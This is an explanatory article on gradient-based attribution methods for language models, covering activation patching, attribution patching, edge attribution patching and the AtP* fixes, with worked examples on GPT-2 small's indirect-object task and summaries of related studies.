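# Gradient-based attribution: finding which internal variables drive a language model's output

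## What does it mean for an internal variable to drive a model's output?

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produced a given output. Each method takes the derivative of the output with respect to a value inside the network, which is the rate at which the output would change if that value changed slightly, and turns it into a score. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, and researchers apply them mostly to language models. The scores take little computation, but how useful they are depends on what "produced" means. Like "drives" or "causes", it can refer to several different relations between an internal value and an output.

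### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer takes the vector as input and adds its result to it. This running sum, one vector per token position, is called the residual stream.

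The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The matches determine the weights in an average of those positions' value vectors, which the head transforms and adds to the stream. A head "attends" to the positions that get large weights. MLP layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 in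 each of its 12 layers) and 36,864 neurons.

### Neurons, directions and features

An internal variable is any quantity the model computes between the tokens and the logits, and its value on a given input is its activation. It can be a single neuron, the output of an attention head at one position, or the whole residual stream at one layer and position. It can also be a direction, in which case its value is the dot product of an activation vector with a unit vector in that direction, which measures how far the activation points that way.

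Directions matter because single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (patterns or concepts) than it has dimensions, and so has to store them as overlapping directions. The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are rare and uncorrelated. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. As the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes, features can be at right angles to each other and still not line up with the neurons.

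A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for looking for such features. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It encodes and decodes like this:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and the entries of f measure how strongly each feature is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most of f at zero. The error never reaches zero, so part of x is always missing from the reconstruction x̂.

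A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. If h is the residual stream at some layer, v the vector and α a number that sets the strength, the model carries on from

h′ = h + αv

in place of h. A common way to obtain v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one mean activation from the other. Intervening on SAE features can do the same job, as in Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3*, which works with Meta's Llama 3 8B.

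Researchers now disagree about whether neurons need replacing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features do. Any claim that a variable drives the output therefore depends on a choice of variable that is still open.

### A running example

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small does it. Their account involves 26 attention heads, with three groups at its core. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John". Name Mover Heads, at the final position, attend to the remaining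 name and copy it to the output.

Finding what causes the answer requires a single number that represents the answer, called the output metric. The usual choice here is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, when the indirect object is the only acceptable next token.

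A head that raises the logits of all names equally matters for the sentence but doesn't help choose Mary over John, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels its effect. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so each component's addition to the stream is roughly an addition to the metric.

The example also needs a second prompt for comparison. The prompt above is the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The two differ by one word, which changes the correct answer to "John".

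### Presence, effect and contribution

People who say that an activation "drives" an output may have any of three questions in mind.

Researchers usually test whether an activation contains a piece of information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. For instance, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained linear probes on neurons to predict whether a given feature was present in the input. A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can read the information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives a clear example, using questions about which of two things causes the other where the right answer contradicts common sense. Probes recovered the causal direction from the activations with an accuracy of at least 0.94, and the models did almost perfectly when they had to pick option A or B, yet they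 gave confident wrong answers to the same questions in yes-or-no form.

The only way to test whether changing an activation would change the output is to intervene on it, and the result depends on the new value. For example, setting an attention head's output to zero can give a different result from setting it to the value it would have had on another prompt.

Another question is whether the activation contributed to this output in this particular run on this prompt. The answer can differ from the previous one in both directions. The Name Mover Heads contributed most of the original output, but when Wang and colleagues disabled them all at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, inactive in this role until then, took over the copying. Conversely, adding a strong enough steering vector for "Paris" while the model processes the prompt will change the output, though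 nothing about Paris contributed to "Mary".

### Activation patching

The standard way to measure effect is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. Run the clean prompt and store the activations. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference. Then run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of one head, overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, let all later layers recompute, and read off the logit difference. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

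recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With invented numbers: if the clean prompt gives +3, the corrupted prompt −3 and the patched run +1.2, the recovery is 4.2/6, or 0.7.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, did this for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on almost the same pair of prompts, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second "John", where the prompts differ, matters. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final position and stays there. The words between have almost no effect at any layer. The experiment shows where the model holds the information about which name is repeated, and when that information moves. It reveals little about what the model computes from it, and Nanda sketches a different mechanism that would fit the same result. A score of 0.5 can also be misleading here, because the two prompts are mirror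 images, with metrics of x and −x, so a patch that wrecked the output and left both names equally likely would score 0.5.

Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" disappears. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the restoring direction denoising and the breaking direction noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only A or B, restoring either is enough, but corrupting just one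 has no effect because the other still carries the signal. Noising therefore finds all three components in the "and" case but only C in the "or" case, and denoising does the opposite.

This is why a null result is weak evidence. In the "and" case, the output depended on information in A, but patching A alone changed nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes an unchanged output after a restoring patch to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which is wrong in this case. The obvious remedy is to patch in both directions, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does, with separate scores from 0 to 1 for recovery and disruption.

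### What the choice of corruption decides

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Everything they share, such as the fact that the sentence is English or that a name should come next, stays invisible. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions for this task, each of which traces something different. Fitted to the running prompt, they look like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
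|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | its identity only, since the position stays the same |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all components relevant to the task |

The choice of corruption can change which heads the method finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the subject and swept over the heads using the logit difference as the metric, they found one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first two names, almost every variant of the method found all three.

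Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping names with adding random noise to the key tokens' vectors, another way of corrupting a prompt. Noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average; under noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a name swap. For factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, the method of corruption changed the height of the main peak by a factor of two to five. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swaps where possible. The same concern applies to ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset.

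The choice of metric can also hide a component's effect. Two heads in GPT-2 small push the model away from the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they used probability as the metric. The corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the original name to 0.03, so a patch could reduce it by at most 0.03, a limit that doesn't apply to logits.

Patching supports definitive causal claims only about the specific intervention and pair of prompts tested, because the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too generous for anything wider.

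### Direct and total effect

An attention head's output affects the logits by many routes. The residual stream carries it directly to the logits, and later heads and MLP layers also take it as input and change what they add. Ordinary patching lets these later components change, so it measures the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the logits when later components keep the values they had before the patch.

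Wang and colleagues separated direct from indirect effects with path patching, which replaces an activation only along chosen paths. They counted paths through MLP layers as direct and blocked only those through other heads. By patching the paths from each head to the logits, they identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) as the Name Movers, and 10.7 and 11.10 as heads that work against the answer. This test didn't identify the S-Inhibition Heads, because they act on the queries of the Name Movers and so almost all of their influence passes through other heads. A measure of direct effects alone would therefore miss a part of the mechanism that the answer depends on.

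Compensation has the opposite result, making the total effect smaller than the direct effect. Suppose a head adds X to the logit difference, and disabling it causes later heads to make up 0.7X, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite from earlier work on self-repair in language models. The direct effect is X and the total effect is 0.3X. Both numbers are correct, but the direct effect is closer to what the head contributed on the prompt, while the total effect is closer to what would happen without it. Any report that gives one score per head therefore has to state which effect the score estimates.

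### The cost of measuring everything

Each patch needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so patching each one takes few runs. Nanda counts the runs for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of width 1,600, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at every position takes 120,000 runs, and doing the same for its 307,200 neurons takes about 30.7 million. Assuming ten runs a second, the heads would take a little over three hours and the neurons about five weeks, for one pair of prompts and one direction of patching. Path patching multiplies the number of runs again, since GPT-2 XL has 705,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head.

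Researchers can run fewer patches by patching whole layers first, then patching smaller parts of only the layers that matter. But the effect of patching a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. Attribution patching avoids this search by using gradients to estimate the effect of each individual patch. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, about 30,000 times less computation than the sweep over heads in GPT-2 XL.

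## How does a gradient score an internal variable?

Attribution patching is fast because it uses the backward pass, the calculation researchers normally use to train neural networks. Its running time hardly depends on how many activations it scores, so scoring every neuron takes about as long as scoring every attention head.

### One backward pass

Let M be the output metric, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Its gradient, ∂M/∂a, is the derivative of M with respect to an activation a. If the gradient is 0.5, raising a by 0.01 raises M by about 0.005. Values computed before a stay fixed while later ones respond, so the gradient is the small-change version of the total effect that ordinary patching measures. An attention head's output is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, with one derivative for each entry.

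Measuring these slopes by trial would take a separate run for each activation, just as patching does. The chain rule from calculus avoids this. If a influences M only through a later activation c, then

∂M/∂a = ∂M/∂c × ∂c/∂a

If a feeds several later activations, its gradient is the sum of the products for all of them. The software can therefore start at the output, where the gradient is +1 for the logit of "Mary", −1 for the logit of "John" and 0 for the logit of every other token. It then works back to the start of the model one layer at a time, computing each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. A single sweep thus yields the gradient for every neuron, head and residual-stream entry at every position. Nanda estimates that the sweep takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

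Training uses the same backward pass to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Attribution leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the gradients with respect to the activations, which training uses only as intermediate results.

### From a slope to a score

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in the activation would change the output. It is a poor measure of contribution, because a neuron can have a large gradient while its activation is zero. The gradient also depends on the activation's scale, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but reduces the neuron's gradient to a tenth of its original value.

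Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes both problems. The product also has a meaning of its own, which comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation that replaces a curve with its tangent line:

M(with a set to 0) ≈ M − a · ∂M/∂a

So a · ∂M/∂a estimates how much deleting the activation a would lower M. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives the score this way for image classifiers, but it replaces M with the network's loss (its error on the task) and takes the absolute value of the product. When a is a vector, the product is a dot product.

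Zero is often a strange point of comparison, though. A neuron might have an activation near 4 on every prompt, in which case deleting it could disrupt the output badly even though the neuron carries no information about which name occurs twice. Attribution patching compares the activation with its value on a matched prompt instead:

score = (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient from the corrupted prompt

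This estimates how far M would rise if a patch restored the clean activation in the corrupted run, which is the denoising direction. The neuron that always sits near 4 now scores about zero. For noising, the gradient comes from the clean prompt and the difference changes sign:

score = (a_corr − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient from the clean prompt

If the corrupted value is zero, the noising score is the negative of gradient times activation. Both formulas rely on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when the patch is large.

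### A worked example

Take a tiny network with two activations, a and b, and the metric

M = 3 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

On the clean prompt, a = 2 and b = 1, so M = 3 · ReLU(2) = 6. On the corrupted prompt, a and b are both 0, so the input to the ReLU is −1 and M = 0.

At the clean point the ReLU is on, and each extra unit of a or b adds 3 to M. Both gradients are therefore 3, and a ranking by gradient alone would put a and b level. The noising scores differ:

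for a: (0 − 2) × 3 = −6

for b: (0 − 1) × 3 = −3

Real interventions give the same numbers. Setting only a to 0 makes the output 3 · ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, a change of −6. Setting only b to 0 makes it 3 · ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 3, a change of −3. If the corrupted prompt had left b at 1, attribution patching would have given b a score of 0, while gradient times activation would still have given it a score of 3.

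The two scores sum to −9, but removing both variables changes M by only −6, because M starts at 6 and can't go below 0.

The exact single effects also sum to −9, so the mismatch doesn't come from the estimate. Each effect is measured with the other variable still in place. Removing a takes the ReLU's input from 2 to 0, which puts M at its minimum, so removing b afterwards changes nothing. In the opposite order, removing b lowers M by 3 and removing a lowers it by the remaining 3. The effect of b is thus −3 or 0, and the effect of a is −6 or −3, depending on which is removed first. Single effects are guaranteed to sum to the joint effect only if M's response to each variable doesn't depend on the value of the other. Many operations in a language model break this condition, including the softmax that sets the attention weights.

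Attribution scores, by contrast, always add up within a layer because they come from a linear formula. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda counts this as an advantage, but in the ReLU example it produces the wrong joint figure, −9. Adding scores across layers can also count the same change twice, because a layer-8 head takes a layer-7 head's output as part of its input, and some of the change in the layer-8 head may be passed on from the layer-7 head.

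### From components to connections

A score for each head doesn't show which heads pass information to which. We can score these connections too because the residual stream is a running sum, so the input x_v to a component v contains one term for each earlier component u. The connection, or edge, from u to v is u's term in that sum. Patching an edge is path patching along that connection alone.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of such a patch with a method they call edge attribution patching:

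score(u → v) = (u_corr − u_clean) · ∂M/∂x_v, with the gradient from the clean prompt

Every edge into v uses the same gradient, the one at the receiving end, because x_v is a plain sum and raising any one term raises the total by the same amount. The backward pass has already computed this gradient, so scoring each edge takes only one more dot product. Syed and colleagues treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate receiving ends, which matters in the "Mary and John" task, where the S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries of the Name Movers. The scores of all the edges that leave u, including the one that runs straight to the logits, add up to the score of u itself.

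To extract a circuit, Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranked the edges by absolute value and kept the top k. They compared the result with that of ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a method Conmy and others had published earlier in 2023. ACDC patches each edge in turn and removes those that hardly affect the output.

Syed and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: indirect object identification, completing a date range with a later year (both in GPT-2 small), and completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. They treated the published circuits as correct, varied how many edges each method kept, and plotted the share of correct edges kept against the share of incorrect edges kept. Edge attribution patching had the largest area under this curve on two tasks. On the third, ACDC beat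 it when using KL divergence, a measure of how far the whole output distribution has moved.

In the indirect object task, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Edges from the Name Movers mostly had negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the heads that reduce this difference mostly had positive scores. Edges from the Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition Heads had scores centred on zero.

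Syed and colleagues call it surprising that an approximation to patching beat ACDC, which actually patches. Accurate estimates don't explain the result, because the scores followed the measured effects only loosely on the documentation task. The benchmark is also imperfect, since hand-made circuits can omit edges that matter. On the documentation task, running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than edge attribution patching alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this order.

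The saving in computation is much clearer. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge, whereas ACDC needs a new forward pass for each edge it tests. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so Syed and colleagues overstate ACDC's computation when they describe it as exponential in the number of components. The three passes produce only the scores. Someone still has to choose k and run the reduced model to see whether it performs the task, so the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is not strictly correct that the three passes are enough to find the circuit.

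The metric must also have a nonzero gradient at the starting point. KL divergence from the original output is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference for this reason.

### Where the scores came from

The same trouble with flat metrics appears in the early work on these scores. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units a small network could do without. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's output, with α = 1 for normal operation and α = 0 for removal, and used the slope at α = 1:

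relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α at that point equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. Their estimate is this product, gradient times activation, with the sign reversed.

One test used a network with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, but its connection weights roughly followed the correlations: 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Judging by the weights, the second and third inputs would also seem to matter. The estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, which correctly singled out the first input. However, that input's true relevance was 5.36, so the estimate was far too small.

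The flat metric in their case was squared error, whose slope goes to zero as the output approaches its target. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. With squared error, the exception unit had a slightly higher relevance score (0.033) than the rule unit (0.029). With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

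Gradients later became a common way to explain image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels to draw a saliency map, which marks the areas that matter for that class. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) took the gradient at a layer inside the network and averaged it over a chosen set of images. Its method also works on the difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible", which serves the same purpose as the logit difference. In the classifier VGG16, the internal unit with the most influence on that difference usually responded to the part of the image showing the car's top.

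Leino and colleagues also tested whether influence picks out better units than activation does. A unit can be very active on an image without the prediction depending on it. From a layer of 4,096 units, they made one version of the network by keeping only the most influential units for a given class, and another by keeping only the units with the highest average activation. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images as chainsaws, the best activation-based version 21%, and the best influence-based version 71%. The influence-based version also did better on the other four classes they tried. These are the best results from a search over how many units to keep, and both versions had the same search.

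Meanwhile, researchers who wanted smaller networks went on using gradient times activation to decide what to remove. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) applied it to image networks. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate on each attention head and arrived at this importance score, where L is the loss:

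I_h = average over inputs of | head output · ∂L/∂(head output) |

The absolute value stops a head's positive and negative effects on different inputs from cancelling. Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could cut 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, a 2018 language model, with no noticeable harm. Results were worse when they ordered the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, possibly because that effect was a net change in performance over a whole test set, so positive and negative effects could cancel.

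Neither ordering accounts for the heads already removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates its scores after every removal, because removing a head changes the gradients and activations of those that remain. Similarly, in the ReLU example, removing b no longer has any effect once a is removed.

Nanda's 2023 post on attribution patching replaced deletion with a comparison between two prompts. He presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, where researchers score every component and then check the highest-scoring ones with real patches. Missing an important component is then worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check only catches components that were wrongly flagged.

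### Which neurons do different tasks use?

The method now works on models far larger than GPT-2. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it to ask whether language models, like human brains, use separate parts for different kinds of thinking. They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, each with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 1.3 to 2.5 million MLP neurons.

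Their 46 tasks cover language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (whether an object floats or sinks) and social reasoning (how someone feels after winning a competition). Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, for example "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model answered correctly both ways, and included a task for a model only if it managed this on at least 60% of the pairs. They then scored every neuron at the last position before the answer:

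score = (z_original − z_alternative) · ∂M/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation and M is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the alternative. They summed the scores over all pairs in a task and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the lists within a model are equally long, two tasks share roughly 23% of their neurons if they come from the same domain and 6% if they don't. Two random lists would share about 0.1%. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks from the same domain have mostly different neurons on their lists.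 The difference between the two averages also depends on the cutoff, and it shrank when they took the top 5% of neurons instead, with overlaps of 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains.

They then ran a causal test. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Over all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. This confirms that the selected neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't check their individual scores or reveal important neurons that the scores missed.

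| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues say the asymmetry holds in every domain, but the evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.074).

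The size of the drops also depends heavily on the kind of intervention. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer, which is harsher than removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' activations this way lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to their average value lowered scores by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. The drop within each domain was larger than the drop outside it under all three methods, so the selectivity is better supported than the headline figure of 25.9.

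Tasks from the same domain tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by sorting the tasks into four clusters, once by neuron overlap and once by prompt similarity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. However, the text measures compared only the prompts, not the answers. Neurons that help write particular digits could be used in many arithmetic tasks, even if the model calculates the results in different ways.

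Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which got both prompts right on only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2 small's ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05). They conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 small is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other six models and has no instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show that ability is the cause.

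## When does the gradient estimate depart from the real effect of an intervention?

The ReLU example worked because its gradients came from the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt the ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Attribution patching then gives these denoising scores:

for a: (2 − 0) × 0 = 0

for b: (1 − 0) × 0 = 0

Restoring a with a real patch changes the output to 3 · ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 3, so the score for a is wrong by 3. The score for b happens to be right, because restoring b alone raises the ReLU's input to 0, where the output is still 0. The gradient describes how M behaves close to the starting point, but restoring a raises the ReLU's input to 1, past the point where the ReLU switches on.

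The score for a is a false negative, meaning that it is near zero even though a matters. Follow-up patches on the top scorers don't catch this kind of error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for false negatives in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes and proposed a fix for each. They call attribution patching with both fixes AtP\*.

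### Saturated attention

When one position already gets nearly all of a head's attention, the softmax that sets the attention weights is nearly flat. A small change to a key or query then barely changes the weights, but a large change can redirect the attention completely.

Suppose an attention head gives one position a weight of 0.999, and the corrupted key would lower that position's score (the softmax input) by 10. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.001 at this point, so attribution patching, which uses a linear estimate, predicts that the weight falls by 0.01. It actually falls by 0.96, to about 0.04, so the estimate captures about 1% of the change.

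The fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For queries, it works like this:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that a real patch of that query would produce.
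4. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of M with respect to the weights.

If A stands for the attention weights, the score is

score = (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂M/∂A, with the gradient from the clean prompt

Keys are harder, because the head compares each key with the queries at its own position and at every later one. Recomputing the weights from scratch for every key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key doesn't change the ratios between the other positions' weights, so a short formula gives the new weights, and the time grows only with the square of the length. The whole fix, for all queries and keys, takes less computation than two forward passes.

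Kramár and colleagues tested it in Pythia-12B on a pair of prompts that ask which country a city is in, Barcelona in one and Beijing in the other. Many of the false negatives were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as we would expect from saturation. The fix removed a large share of them.

### Effects that cancel

The second cause is cancellation between an activation's direct and indirect effects, which can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the linear approximation gives −9.9 for the indirect effect, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

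Self-repair creates this situation because later heads make up for a lost contribution, an indirect effect that opposes the direct one. If they restore 70% of the contribution, a 10% error in the estimated repair changes the estimated total effect by about a quarter. If they restore 95%, the same 10% error is nearly twice as large as the total effect and can reverse the sign of the estimate.

Self-repair could also cause the opposite mistake, an overestimate. When heads compensate only after a large change, as those that took over from the Name Movers in GPT-2 small did, their response may have almost no slope at the clean point. The gradient would then leave out the repair, and the score would be close to the direct effect, which is larger than the total effect.

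GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer. Each pass zeroes the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. With L layers, this gives L estimates for every activation. GradDrop sums their absolute values and divides by L − 1 rather than L, because the estimate that drops the activation's own layer is always zero.

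In the example with +10 and −9.9, suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 10, dropping the activation's own layer gives 0, and dropping any one of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 2.2)/23, or about 0.53, compared with 0.1 before and a true effect of 1. The score is now large enough for someone to check the activation with a real patch, though it is still inaccurate and has lost its sign.

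GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three of the worst false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons on the city prompts. Cancellation is a good explanation for two of them, because their direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third false negative had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

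### How well AtP\* finds important components

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest real effects and confirm them with real patches. Attribution patching needed far fewer than any method without gradients, such as patching random subsets, or blocks of components and then searching the strongest blocks. AtP\* needed fewer still. The advantage didn't depend on carefully matched prompts, since both methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

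Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Neither fix guarantees that the method finds every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random sets of components and compare the average effect of the sets that include a given component with that of the sets that don't. They then use a statistical test to turn this difference into an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top-scoring group.

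Their evaluation tests rankings, not how close the scores are in size to the real effects. It also doesn't count false positives, since running the real patches would reveal them.

### The error as a curvature term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the size of the error. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so they look at the next one. If δ is the change that a patch makes to an activation and g is the gradient of M at the starting point, then

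true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation's entries. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The first term is the attribution patching score, so the error is the sum of the other two. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the path of the patch, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ.

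The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the score. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

If M = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 2, the gradient at 1 is 2 and δ is 1, so attribution patching estimates a change of 2. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, and R is 0.5. The corrected estimate is 3, which equals the true change in M, from 1 to 4. The correction is exact because the third and higher derivatives of a² are zero.

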